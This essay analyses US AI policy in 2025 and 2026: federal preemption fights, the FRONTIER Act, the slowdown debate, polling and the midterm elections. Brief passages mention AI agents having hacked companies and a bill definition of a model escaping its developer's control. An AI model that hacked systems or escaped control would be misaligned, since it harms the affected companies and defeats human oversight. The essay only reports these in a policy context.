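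The exemptions applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that social media companies would call any rule against addicting children an undue burden. Public Citizen wrote in *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025) that the new wording "fixes nothing". Blackburn herself abandoned the deal late on 30 June. News From The States reports that she found the deal weaker than the Kids Online Safety Act, a proposed federal law on how online platforms treat minors.

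### What moved the deciding senators

Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so four of them could remove the moratorium if every Democrat joined them. Susan Collins co-sponsored Blackburn's amendment to remove it, and News From The States lists Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and Ron Johnson as likely opponents of the moratorium.

Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it. The Daily Caller News Foundation names Thom Tillis as the only senator who voted to keep it, which means Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the compromise failed, senators who still liked the idea had little reason to defend it in an all-night session on a budget bill they wanted to pass.

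Axios (2025) gives two reasons for Republican resistance. Some senators thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some disliked a provision that put popular federal grants for internet access at risk. Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians. A senator could hold any of these views without worrying about biased hiring or loss of control over AI. The moratorium would also have covered state laws on catastrophic risk, so they escaped it along with laws on deepfakes and children's safety. The vote did not require anyone to think differently about catastrophic risk, so this was not carry-over.

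Blackburn was also open to preemption. In December she proposed a single federal rulebook that would protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", according to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In July she had objected that states would lose their protections before Congress replaced them. An opponent like Butler wanted states to stay free to go further than Congress. Both could vote against a moratorium that offered nothing in return, but they might disagree about a federal law with good rules for children.

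### The executive order and the White House framework

In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to put preemption into the annual defence bill. Reason reports that House Republicans Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy opposed this as an attack on federalism, and that the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, doubted the defence bill was the right place for it. The White House held back a leaked draft executive order after Republican lawmakers complained.

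Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump used lawsuits and federal funding instead. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify such laws.

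According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, the department had to flag laws that distort "truthful outputs", burden interstate commerce, or raise constitutional concerns. The first test is close to Musk's complaint that developers teach AI to lie, and it gave officials an ideological reason to attack laws against biased results. The order's commerce test gave them an economic reason to attack almost any state AI law, even one that makes companies report dangerous incidents and does not change what a model tells its users.

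Republican governor Ron DeSantis of Florida replied that "an executive order can't block states". Steve Bannon also criticized the administration. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sacks promised to leave state laws on children's online safety alone, which answered one of Blackburn's objections from July.

The order produced little at first. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's review was still unfinished in May. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC answered that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

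Only Congress could settle the matter, so on 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page legislative framework calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to protect children, keep electricity costs from surging, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). These requests could appeal to several of the groups that had defeated the moratorium, but they don't cover discrimination or loss of control.

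The offer to artists was weaker than it looked. National Law Review notes that the framework treats training AI on copyrighted work as lawful and leaves disputes about it to the courts. A songwriter might get protection against a fake of her voice but no payment for the songs a company used to train its model.

### Pressure on Colorado and Utah

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law on algorithmic discrimination with the weaker disclosure law, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original. EPIC complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The threat of losing in court may have strengthened those who had doubted the original law from the start, such as Governor Polis.

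The Senate's 2025 vote preserved Colorado's AI law along with every other state AI law, but the senators had not endorsed Colorado's law itself. When the administration attacked that law separately, the state could hardly count on support from Republicans who had been defending children and musicians.

In Utah the administration opposed a bill that is much harder to call left-wing. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, wrote HB 286 to regulate developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53. The largest developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and a child protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot that minors were likely to use. Companies would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued.

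A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill went no further. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia later beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

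HB 286 addressed both a long-term risk and a present-day harm that conservatives take seriously, and a Republican in a conservative state wrote it. None of this persuaded the White House, even though Sacks had promised to spare child-safety laws. The letter more likely reflects the administration's opposition to any state regulation of frontier developers than hostility to "woke AI."

State legislatures kept passing AI laws anyway. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law that covers employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people, although CCIA had asked him to veto it.

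### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but left them free to regulate how people use the models. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that technology companies would use the provision to get state laws struck down in court.

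Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft because a single bill might have had to go through eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They put the rules for the most powerful models into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. The table lists the bill's main duties, based on its text and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Larger developers must also meet the duties of smaller ones.

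| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risk; get a yearly independent audit |
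| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to check continuously whether precautions are adequate |

The bill defines catastrophic risk using SB 53's thresholds for casualties and damage. It also requires the model to have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.

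The bill's enforcement powers go further than SB 53's. If an outside organization finds that a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days at first, and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke the order could go to prison.

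Outside organizations would judge a developer's precautions adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model likely to speed up cancer research could therefore pass with a greater risk of disaster than one that writes advertisements. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that companies with a strong incentive to release their models would make this comparison first.

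### What Section 9(b) would override

Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and the reporting of incidents. Trahan's office names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets. The bill then lists what states may still do:

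- apply general laws that do not single out AI developers
- regulate businesses and people who use AI, including through civil-rights, privacy and consumer law
- protect minors, for example from sexual content or chatbots that promote self-harm
- set rules for the state government's own use of AI.

Utah's failed HB 286 shows how this division would work. If the bill had become law, Section 9 would probably have treated its parts as follows.

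| Part of HB 286 | Result under Section 9 |
|---|---|
| Safety plan | Overridden where it concerns catastrophic risk |
| Incident reports to the state | Mostly overridden |
| Child protection plan for chatbots | Saved |
| Whistleblowers' right to sue | Probably saved, because it falls outside the three areas |

Suppose a Utah employer used one of these developers' models to screen job applicants, and the model unfairly rejected Black applicants. The state could still punish the employer under civil-rights law. A state law requiring the developer to test the model for racial bias before release would be more likely to be preempted, because the exception for civil-rights law does not cover rules on how developers train, test or release models. Such a law might still survive, since the three preempted areas mostly concern catastrophic risk.

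The area of incident reporting has less clear limits. It includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with a serious safeguard failure as one example. If a chatbot's safeguards failed and it encouraged an adult to self-harm, a court might decide that a state could not make the developer report it. A state could still require the report if the user were a child, because of the exception for minors. Americans for Responsible Innovation raises a similar concern, that a provision meant for catastrophic risk could also block laws protecting patients and consumers.

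Preemption would also cover more companies than the federal duties would. Section 9 applies to anyone who builds or owns an AI model, but only those with models above 10²⁶ operations would have federal duties. A smaller developer could be exempt from a state reporting rule and have no federal one to follow. Preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their plans. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

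Even so, the narrower clause won over some critics of the June draft. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that the advocacy group Public Knowledge decided to support the bill because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

### The proposal for a federal floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could enforce stricter laws but not weaker ones. The version introduced in July also sets a maximum, so states could not add duties in the three areas even if those duties protected people better.

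Comparing a state law with the federal minimum may be difficult. HB 286 would have given whistleblowers a right to sue, which the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not, but Utah lawmakers were still considering whether to require audits. If a state law protects whistleblowers better than the federal one but requires no audits, a court could compare each duty separately or judge the laws as a whole, and the two methods might give different answers about which law is stricter. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

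A federal floor would suit Butler, who wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. It would help companies less, because they would still face different rules in states that went beyond it. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

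The bill could also lose its Republican co-author because of the change. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to it and that Trahan might go ahead without him. According to the same report, she wants to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their own successors.

### How much a federal law should cover

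Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal bill should cover only catastrophic risk or also children's chatbots and liability, a company's duty to pay for harm it causes.

One argument for a narrow bill is that more people can accept it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits, so Congress could act on these quickly. A second argument is that catastrophes cross state borders. Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle them while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. A narrow law also need not weaken protection against present-day harms if its preemption is equally narrow.

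Blackburn's attempt to combine preemption with the Kids Online Safety Act shows the risk of a broader package. A Washington Examiner opinion article, *A last-ditch effort to enact online censorship* (2026), argues that the children's bill is too unpopular to pass alone and threatens free speech. Someone who agrees would have to oppose the AI provisions too or accept a bill they consider censorship. In December 2025, a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harms to children, some about chatbots. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues note that many of the narrower bills had bipartisan support, while the Kids Online Safety Act divided the parties, partly over preemption.

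The first argument for a broad law is that a narrow one leaves some people unprotected. The FRONTIER Act would let Utah protect children from chatbots but would do nothing for children in states without such a law. Preemption is also valuable to the industry, so lawmakers who trade it for rules that cover only catastrophic risks may have less to offer later in exchange for children's safety rules. Blackburn has used preemption as a bargaining chip in this way.

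Liability is harder to classify as a present-day or long-term concern, because a right to sue can help victims of present-day harms and also make companies more careful about severe risks. It also doesn't require a regulator to foresee every danger. However, compensation is of little use after a disaster that kills the victims or causes more damage than the company can pay for, so liability can't replace precautions. The FRONTIER Act would limit some lawsuits. If a model caused a catastrophe, people could sue the licensed organization that had assessed it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

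Lawmakers have mostly put liability into separate bills. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. Both bills would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Keeping liability separate lets a supporter of audits vote for them without accepting new lawsuits, but it also means Congress could pass the audits and never return to liability.

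AP reported on 4 December 2026 that lawmakers had not agreed on preemption or on which core ideas should go into a final bill. Democrats had won both chambers in November, but Trump could still veto their bills, and the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced in January if the outgoing Congress did not pass it. At the 1 December panel, Schruers expected some federal action, though perhaps not a comprehensive law. Butler did not expect Trump to sign a bill within a year, and Fiefia planned to reintroduce his own bill in the Utah legislature.

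## The slowdown debate and the US midterm elections of 2026

While lawmakers argued about federal preemption, the danger of AI destroying humanity became a national political issue. Within about a week in September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in protest, the heads of rival AI companies called for slower development, and President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. By then, candidates in both parties were campaigning against data centres, the computing facilities that run AI. After the midterm elections on 3 November, groups that want stricter AI laws claimed that voters had sided with them.

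### A resignation, a call to slow down and a "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit Anthropic because he believed the company was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed there, said Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction above 10 percent. On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay asking companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to regulate. He warned of mass economic disruption as well as cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, as did nearly 1,400 other employees of leading AI companies.

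Trump replied on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In other posts he blamed an "AI Hoax" on the "Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared it to their "Global Warming Scam". The Los Angeles Times opinion column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* describes similar responses from his allies. David Sacks spoke of an "orchestrated media campaign", and Vice President Vance called the executives' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse".

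Trump compared AI risk to global warming, a dispute on which most of his supporters already had a position. This is not strictly carry-over, because global warming is not an AI harm. Anthropic is a closer case. Trump had called the company woke during its quarrel with the Defense Department in February, and seven months later its staff and chief executive started the debate about slowing down. Some of his supporters may have distrusted their warning because of that quarrel, though no poll has measured this.

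Not all Republicans followed Trump; Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson, Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis remained sceptical of rapid AI development. Speaker Mike Johnson did not want Congress to take up the issue, but the Los Angeles Times column lists Hawley and Ted Cruz among those who did. In 2024 Cruz had called existential dangers "all theoretical". At a hearing in September 2026 he said, "If you’re about to destroy the world, how about, don’t", while opposing a waiver of some antitrust rules. AI companies had suggested the waiver, which might have made it easier for them to agree to slow down together.

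Bernie Sanders and Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. They wanted different restrictions on AI but gave similar reasons. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Sanders's complaint that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon urged people not to trust "anything" that AI oligarchs said, and objected that anyone who opposed faster development was accused of supporting China. Both made the argument about concentrated power that researchers had proposed as a basis for an alliance. Bannon could therefore support a slowdown without trusting the executives who were also asking for one.

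The American Conservative called "an AI-maximalist Republican Party and an AI-skeptical Democratic Party" the most likely outcome by 2028. In September, party leaders were moving in that direction faster than their voters.

### Fear and the remedy in the polls

The London firm Public First (not the American campaign group of the same name) polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, partly before and partly after Trump's first post. The table gives the results by 2024 presidential vote, as reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The "at least a moderate risk" row is the sum of the three rows above it, and the first column includes people who voted for neither candidate.

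| Answer (percent) | All adults | Trump voters | Harris voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Significant risk | 20 | 17 | 26 | 9 |
| Moderate risk | 26 | 27 | 29 | 2 |
| At least a moderate risk | 63 | 61 | 72 | 11 |
| Pause AI development | 48 | 44 | 58 | 14 |
| Continue development | 31 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Don't know | 22 | 16 | 13 | 3 |

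Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, gives slightly different totals for fear, 60 percent of Trump voters and 70 percent of Harris voters. With either set of figures, the gap between the two groups is only three or four points wider on a pause than on fear. If each group had about 700 people, chance alone could produce a difference that small. The groups differ more clearly in their margin of preference for a pause over continued development, which was 30 points among Harris voters and only four among Trump voters.

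Based on the totals, at least 17 percent of Trump voters and 14 percent of Harris voters saw a serious danger but did not want a pause. They may have thought that China would not stop, or that the benefits were worth a moderate risk.

An Associated Press-NORC poll shows a larger partisan difference over the remedy. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that most Democrats and most Republicans considered it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Almost nobody opposes human control, but the pace of development affects profits and the rivalry with China, and Republicans were more likely to treat that rivalry as a priority.

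A poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, found a smaller partisan gap than Politico's, although it asked about a stricter measure than a pause. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 72 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans supported it. Data for Progress published the results the day after Coxon resigned, so respondents had not yet heard Trump call the danger a hoax. The questions were also worded differently, so comparing the two polls can't show whether his posts widened the gap.

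Politico's two options also left out slowing down, which many people prefer to stopping. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47 percent wanted companies to slow the development of powerful systems, and 30 percent wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that respondents preferred slowing AI to stopping it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they delayed development. 52 percent worried about people using AI to do harm and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents, so demand for safety rules does not depend on fear of losing control.

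### How the gap in fear opened

In 2023 the partisan gap in fear of AI was absent or reversed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that year found that 70 percent of 2020 Trump voters and 60 percent of Biden voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind, BusinessWorld reports. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that in July about three in four Democrats, and a similar share of Republicans, thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The think tank behind the July poll favours caution about AI.

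YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent. The 17-point gap is wider than Politico's, perhaps because people who call themselves liberal or conservative hold firmer views than voters in general.

Trump's posts can't account for most of this gap, since conservatives did not become less afraid. Some of the gap also existed before September. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March, found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans worried that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race.

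One possible cause is the Democrats' falling opinion of AI companies. If people who distrust the companies over jobs or surveillance also come to expect a catastrophe from them, that distrust has carried over from present-day harms to long-term risks. Distrust had the opposite effect on the critics of 2023. But Democrats had also lost the presidency to a man who opposed AI regulation, and by September it was widely known that AI agents had hacked other companies. Polls taken years apart can't separate these causes.

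Ordinary liberals seem not to share the suspicion that AI leaders' warnings are a sales pitch. Engagious, a research firm, tested the argument that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of catastrophe. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In Politico's poll, only 26 percent of all adults thought the warnings were a marketing stunt. Engagious also found support for policies such as a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not respondents feared a catastrophe.

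Not every study finds a political divide. Clearer Thinking reports that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

### Data centres, bills, jobs and children

Few Americans vote based on a fear of extinction from AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from early summer. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Campaigns therefore needed issues closer to voters' daily lives.

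Data centres suited advocates of a slowdown because each one is a visible building in a particular town, where it uses electricity and water and where local officials can refuse it permission. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. It interprets the protests partly as a proxy for anxiety about jobs and about a few companies' control over AI.

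At first Democrats were more hostile to data centres than Republicans were. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey from February and March in which 57 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area. But only 28 percent of Republicans were in favour. By September, according to Common Dreams, an AP poll found about 60 percent support for limits on new data centres regardless of party.

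Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* shows how candidates of both parties used the issue, usually against whichever opponent had courted the industry:

- In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former senator, spent millions on advertisements calling Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers".
- In Pennsylvania, Republican Stacy Garrity accused Democratic governor Josh Shapiro of "rolling out the red carpet" for developers, and he imposed new restrictions.
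- In Wisconsin, Republican Tom Tiffany, a close Trump ally, nicknamed his opponent "data center David Crowley".
- In Texas, Republican governor Greg Abbott, who had once promoted his state as a centre of AI development, proposed limits in rural areas after his Democratic opponent attacked him.
- In Wyoming, Republican Chuck Gray won a House primary after calling for a federal ban.

Trump took the complaint about electricity bills more seriously than the one about extinction. He asked companies to pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades their data centres need, so that local customers would not have to. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, OpenAI and xAI signed the pledge.

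About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, almost the same share as said this about human control of AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that his main worry was self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". In Annenberg's survey, 37 percent of Democrats but 21 percent of Republicans were at least somewhat worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI.

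Politicians on different sides of the campaign also spoke about children. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat backed by supporters of regulation, promised rules for chatbots. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat with industry support, said AI might cure cancer but "could also destroy our kids".

It is less clear that anger about data centres helps the case for reducing catastrophic risk. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes fear of extinction and opposition to data centres as two distinct channels of opposition to AI. Someone who objects to a data centre because of its water use can think extinction by AI is nonsense, yet could still support the same moratorium as someone in AI safety who wants to slow AI down. The moratorium may do little to slow AI down if companies build elsewhere. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think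 tank, cites Google's $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia as a sign that they might.

### Two kinds of opposition to the industry

Several super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, worked on AI in 2026. They are often sorted into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" groups, but in *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) divides the pro-safety groups by motive into those that worry mainly about catastrophe and those that worry mainly about who controls AI.

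| Group | Money and leadership | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman | Regulation that slows American AI |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and other Anthropic staff | Catastrophic risk |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees and teachers' unions | Corporate power |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | Corporate power |

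Public First accepts money from Anthropic and supports candidates in both parties, because it wants both to take up AI safety. Its fund for Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy, and its fund for Republicans is called Defending Our Values; neither name refers to catastrophe. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic", which would presumably include Anthropic's money. Gage writes that groups of this kind want to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. That would undermine Public First's attempt to keep AI safety bipartisan.

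People concerned with catastrophic risk and people concerned with AI ethics could still work towards the same results. Public First backed Scott Wiener, who wrote California's laws on catastrophic risk, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Gage notes that AI ethics had no election spending of its own, so a group worried about catastrophe helped elect Rutinel, who was known for addressing one of AI ethics' main concerns.

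### What the groups spent

Estimates of the spending vary with the method of counting.

| Whose count | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First's own figures, in a wire report carried by NDTV Profit | Public First | More than $63 million |
| The same wire report | Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
| Gage, from federal election filings compiled by Transformer to 6 November | "Pro-safety" groups | $44.4 million |
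| Gage, from the same filings | "Pro-innovation" groups | $27.9 million |

The federal filings cover independent expenditures, such as advertisements for or against a candidate for Congress. A group's own total may also include other costs and spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. Estimates of Leading the Future's support vary even for one Senate candidate, Darline Graham of South Carolina, from $3.2 million in the filings to $4.1 million in the wire report and $4.8 million in other press accounts. By both methods, supporters of stricter rules still outspent their opponents.

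White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of that, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI groups.

### The results in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. According to the wire report, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future, the industry's group, which had two races still undecided.

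Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, however. White describes the same tactic in the crypto industry, whose main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Gage found that Leading the Future lost the three competitive general-election races it chose, including Graham's in heavily Republican South Carolina, where her opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

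Voters decided on data centres in local ballot measures. Gage counts 41 measures in ten states, all but one of which, in Harwood, North Dakota, went against the industry. According to the wire report, 43 cities voted for restrictions. The Cato Institute points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules and approval requirements.

In NBC's national exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brad Carson, a co-founder of Public First, celebrated "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

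### Did present-day harms win votes for AI safety?

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. AI safety would have benefited only if that anger changed people's votes and those votes went to candidates because of their support for rules on dangerous AI, and there is little evidence for either.

The 56 percent in the exit poll probably overstates how much AI mattered, because it is easy to agree that something was a major factor when a pollster names it. When voters had to pick their most important issue in an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 1 percent chose AI and data centres, according to the Cato Institute. In a Gallup poll, the subject ranked tenth out of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. AI could still have changed the result in close races. In Ohio, where Brown beat Husted,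 55 percent of voters called it a crucial or major factor, and those voters were more likely to favour Brown, the Democrat. But the exit poll can't show whether data centres turned them against Husted or people who already disliked him gave data centres as a reason.

The Democratic wave explains most of the results at least as well as AI does. Gage lists four Democrats as Public First's general-election winners, but of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Public First had supported all nine, so if voters had been rewarding its position on AI, more of the Republicans should have won. Party also mattered more than which AI group had helped the candidate in Florida's 25th district, where Public First's Republican, Scott Singer, lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future.

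The groups opposed to corporate power targeted ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. Their lists total 11 because Husted appears on both. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez of California, was a Democrat who lost in a good year for his party. His defeat is better evidence of a penalty for industry ties, but many other things can decide a single race.

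Wiener's victory is also weak evidence about swing voters, because a San Francisco district would probably have elected a Democrat anyway. Rutinel won in Colorado's more competitive 8th district, but he was also a Democrat running in a Democratic year.

A primary removes the effect of the partisan wave because all the candidates belong to one party. The most prominent test was in Manhattan in June, when Alex Bores, the architect of New York's frontier AI law, ran for the Democratic nomination to the House. He lost after Public First spent $15 million for him, nearly a quarter of its reported total, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. If concern about AI were enough to win votes for a safety candidate, Democratic voters in a city with a well-known AI legislator should have been among the easiest to persuade. The primary took place before the July hacks and the September debate,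 and voters may have preferred his rival for unrelated reasons, but the result is still evidence against the claim that AI safety was a winning issue in itself.

The ballot measures are the best evidence that a present-day harm influenced how people voted, because people could vote on data centres without having to choose a candidate or a party. They provide no such evidence for long-term risks, because none of the restrictions concerned what an AI model might do.

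The campaign may have affected politicians more than voters. After Bores's defeat, OpenAI employees protested against Brockman's donations, and he withdrew a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not give again. Donalds accepted the group's help and then supported state AI regulation that its donors oppose. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expected members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money on this issue.

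Jon Ossoff, who won re-election to the Senate in Georgia, combined the two concerns in his victory speech by attacking "tech titans" who build bunkers for themselves while warning that their product could cause human extinction. A Democrat can easily use that argument because it turns the executives' warnings against them. It is less useful to a Republican who wants safety rules but has to defend Trump.

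The losses among Public First's Republicans could matter more than its Democratic victories. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of a bill such as the FRONTIER Act will need Republican votes as well as Trump's signature. Public First had hoped to elect Republicans who would provide some of those votes, but most of the ones it chose will not be in Congress.

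## The dispute within AI safety over political distance

People in AI safety disagree about how to win the Republican support that a federal law on catastrophic risk would need, and much of the disagreement is about present-day harms. AI ethics is widely seen as left-wing, so a safety group that works with people in that field may put off Republicans, but one that avoids them may lose allies who understand how AI already hurts people. Essays and online discussions offer four pieces of advice, each based on an assumption about how voters and politicians react.

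### Distance without hostility

The most cautious advice is for safety groups to stay separate from AI ethics without opposing it. They would not present themselves as part of the same movement, but they also would not belittle research on bias or compete with it for attention. They would describe loss of control as a technical problem that threatens everyone, and avoid framing it as a fight between socialism and capitalism. They would look for experts trusted by each party to sign the same statements, and give journalists of different political leanings the same early access to research.

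This caution makes sense if polarization is hard to reverse. A party that made opposition to AI safety part of its identity might not change its position in the few years that many people in the field think are left. Gun control shows how an issue can become partisan. Many Americans once discussed it as a matter of crime prevention. At the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention, members who wanted to defend gun rights took over an organization that had concentrated on hunting, and the parties later divided over gun control. A safety group that was not working on bias anyway also gives up little by keeping its distance.

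The gun example also gives a reason to doubt the advice, however. Opponents of gun control changed the issue, and supporters of gun control could hardly have prevented that by choosing their allies more carefully.

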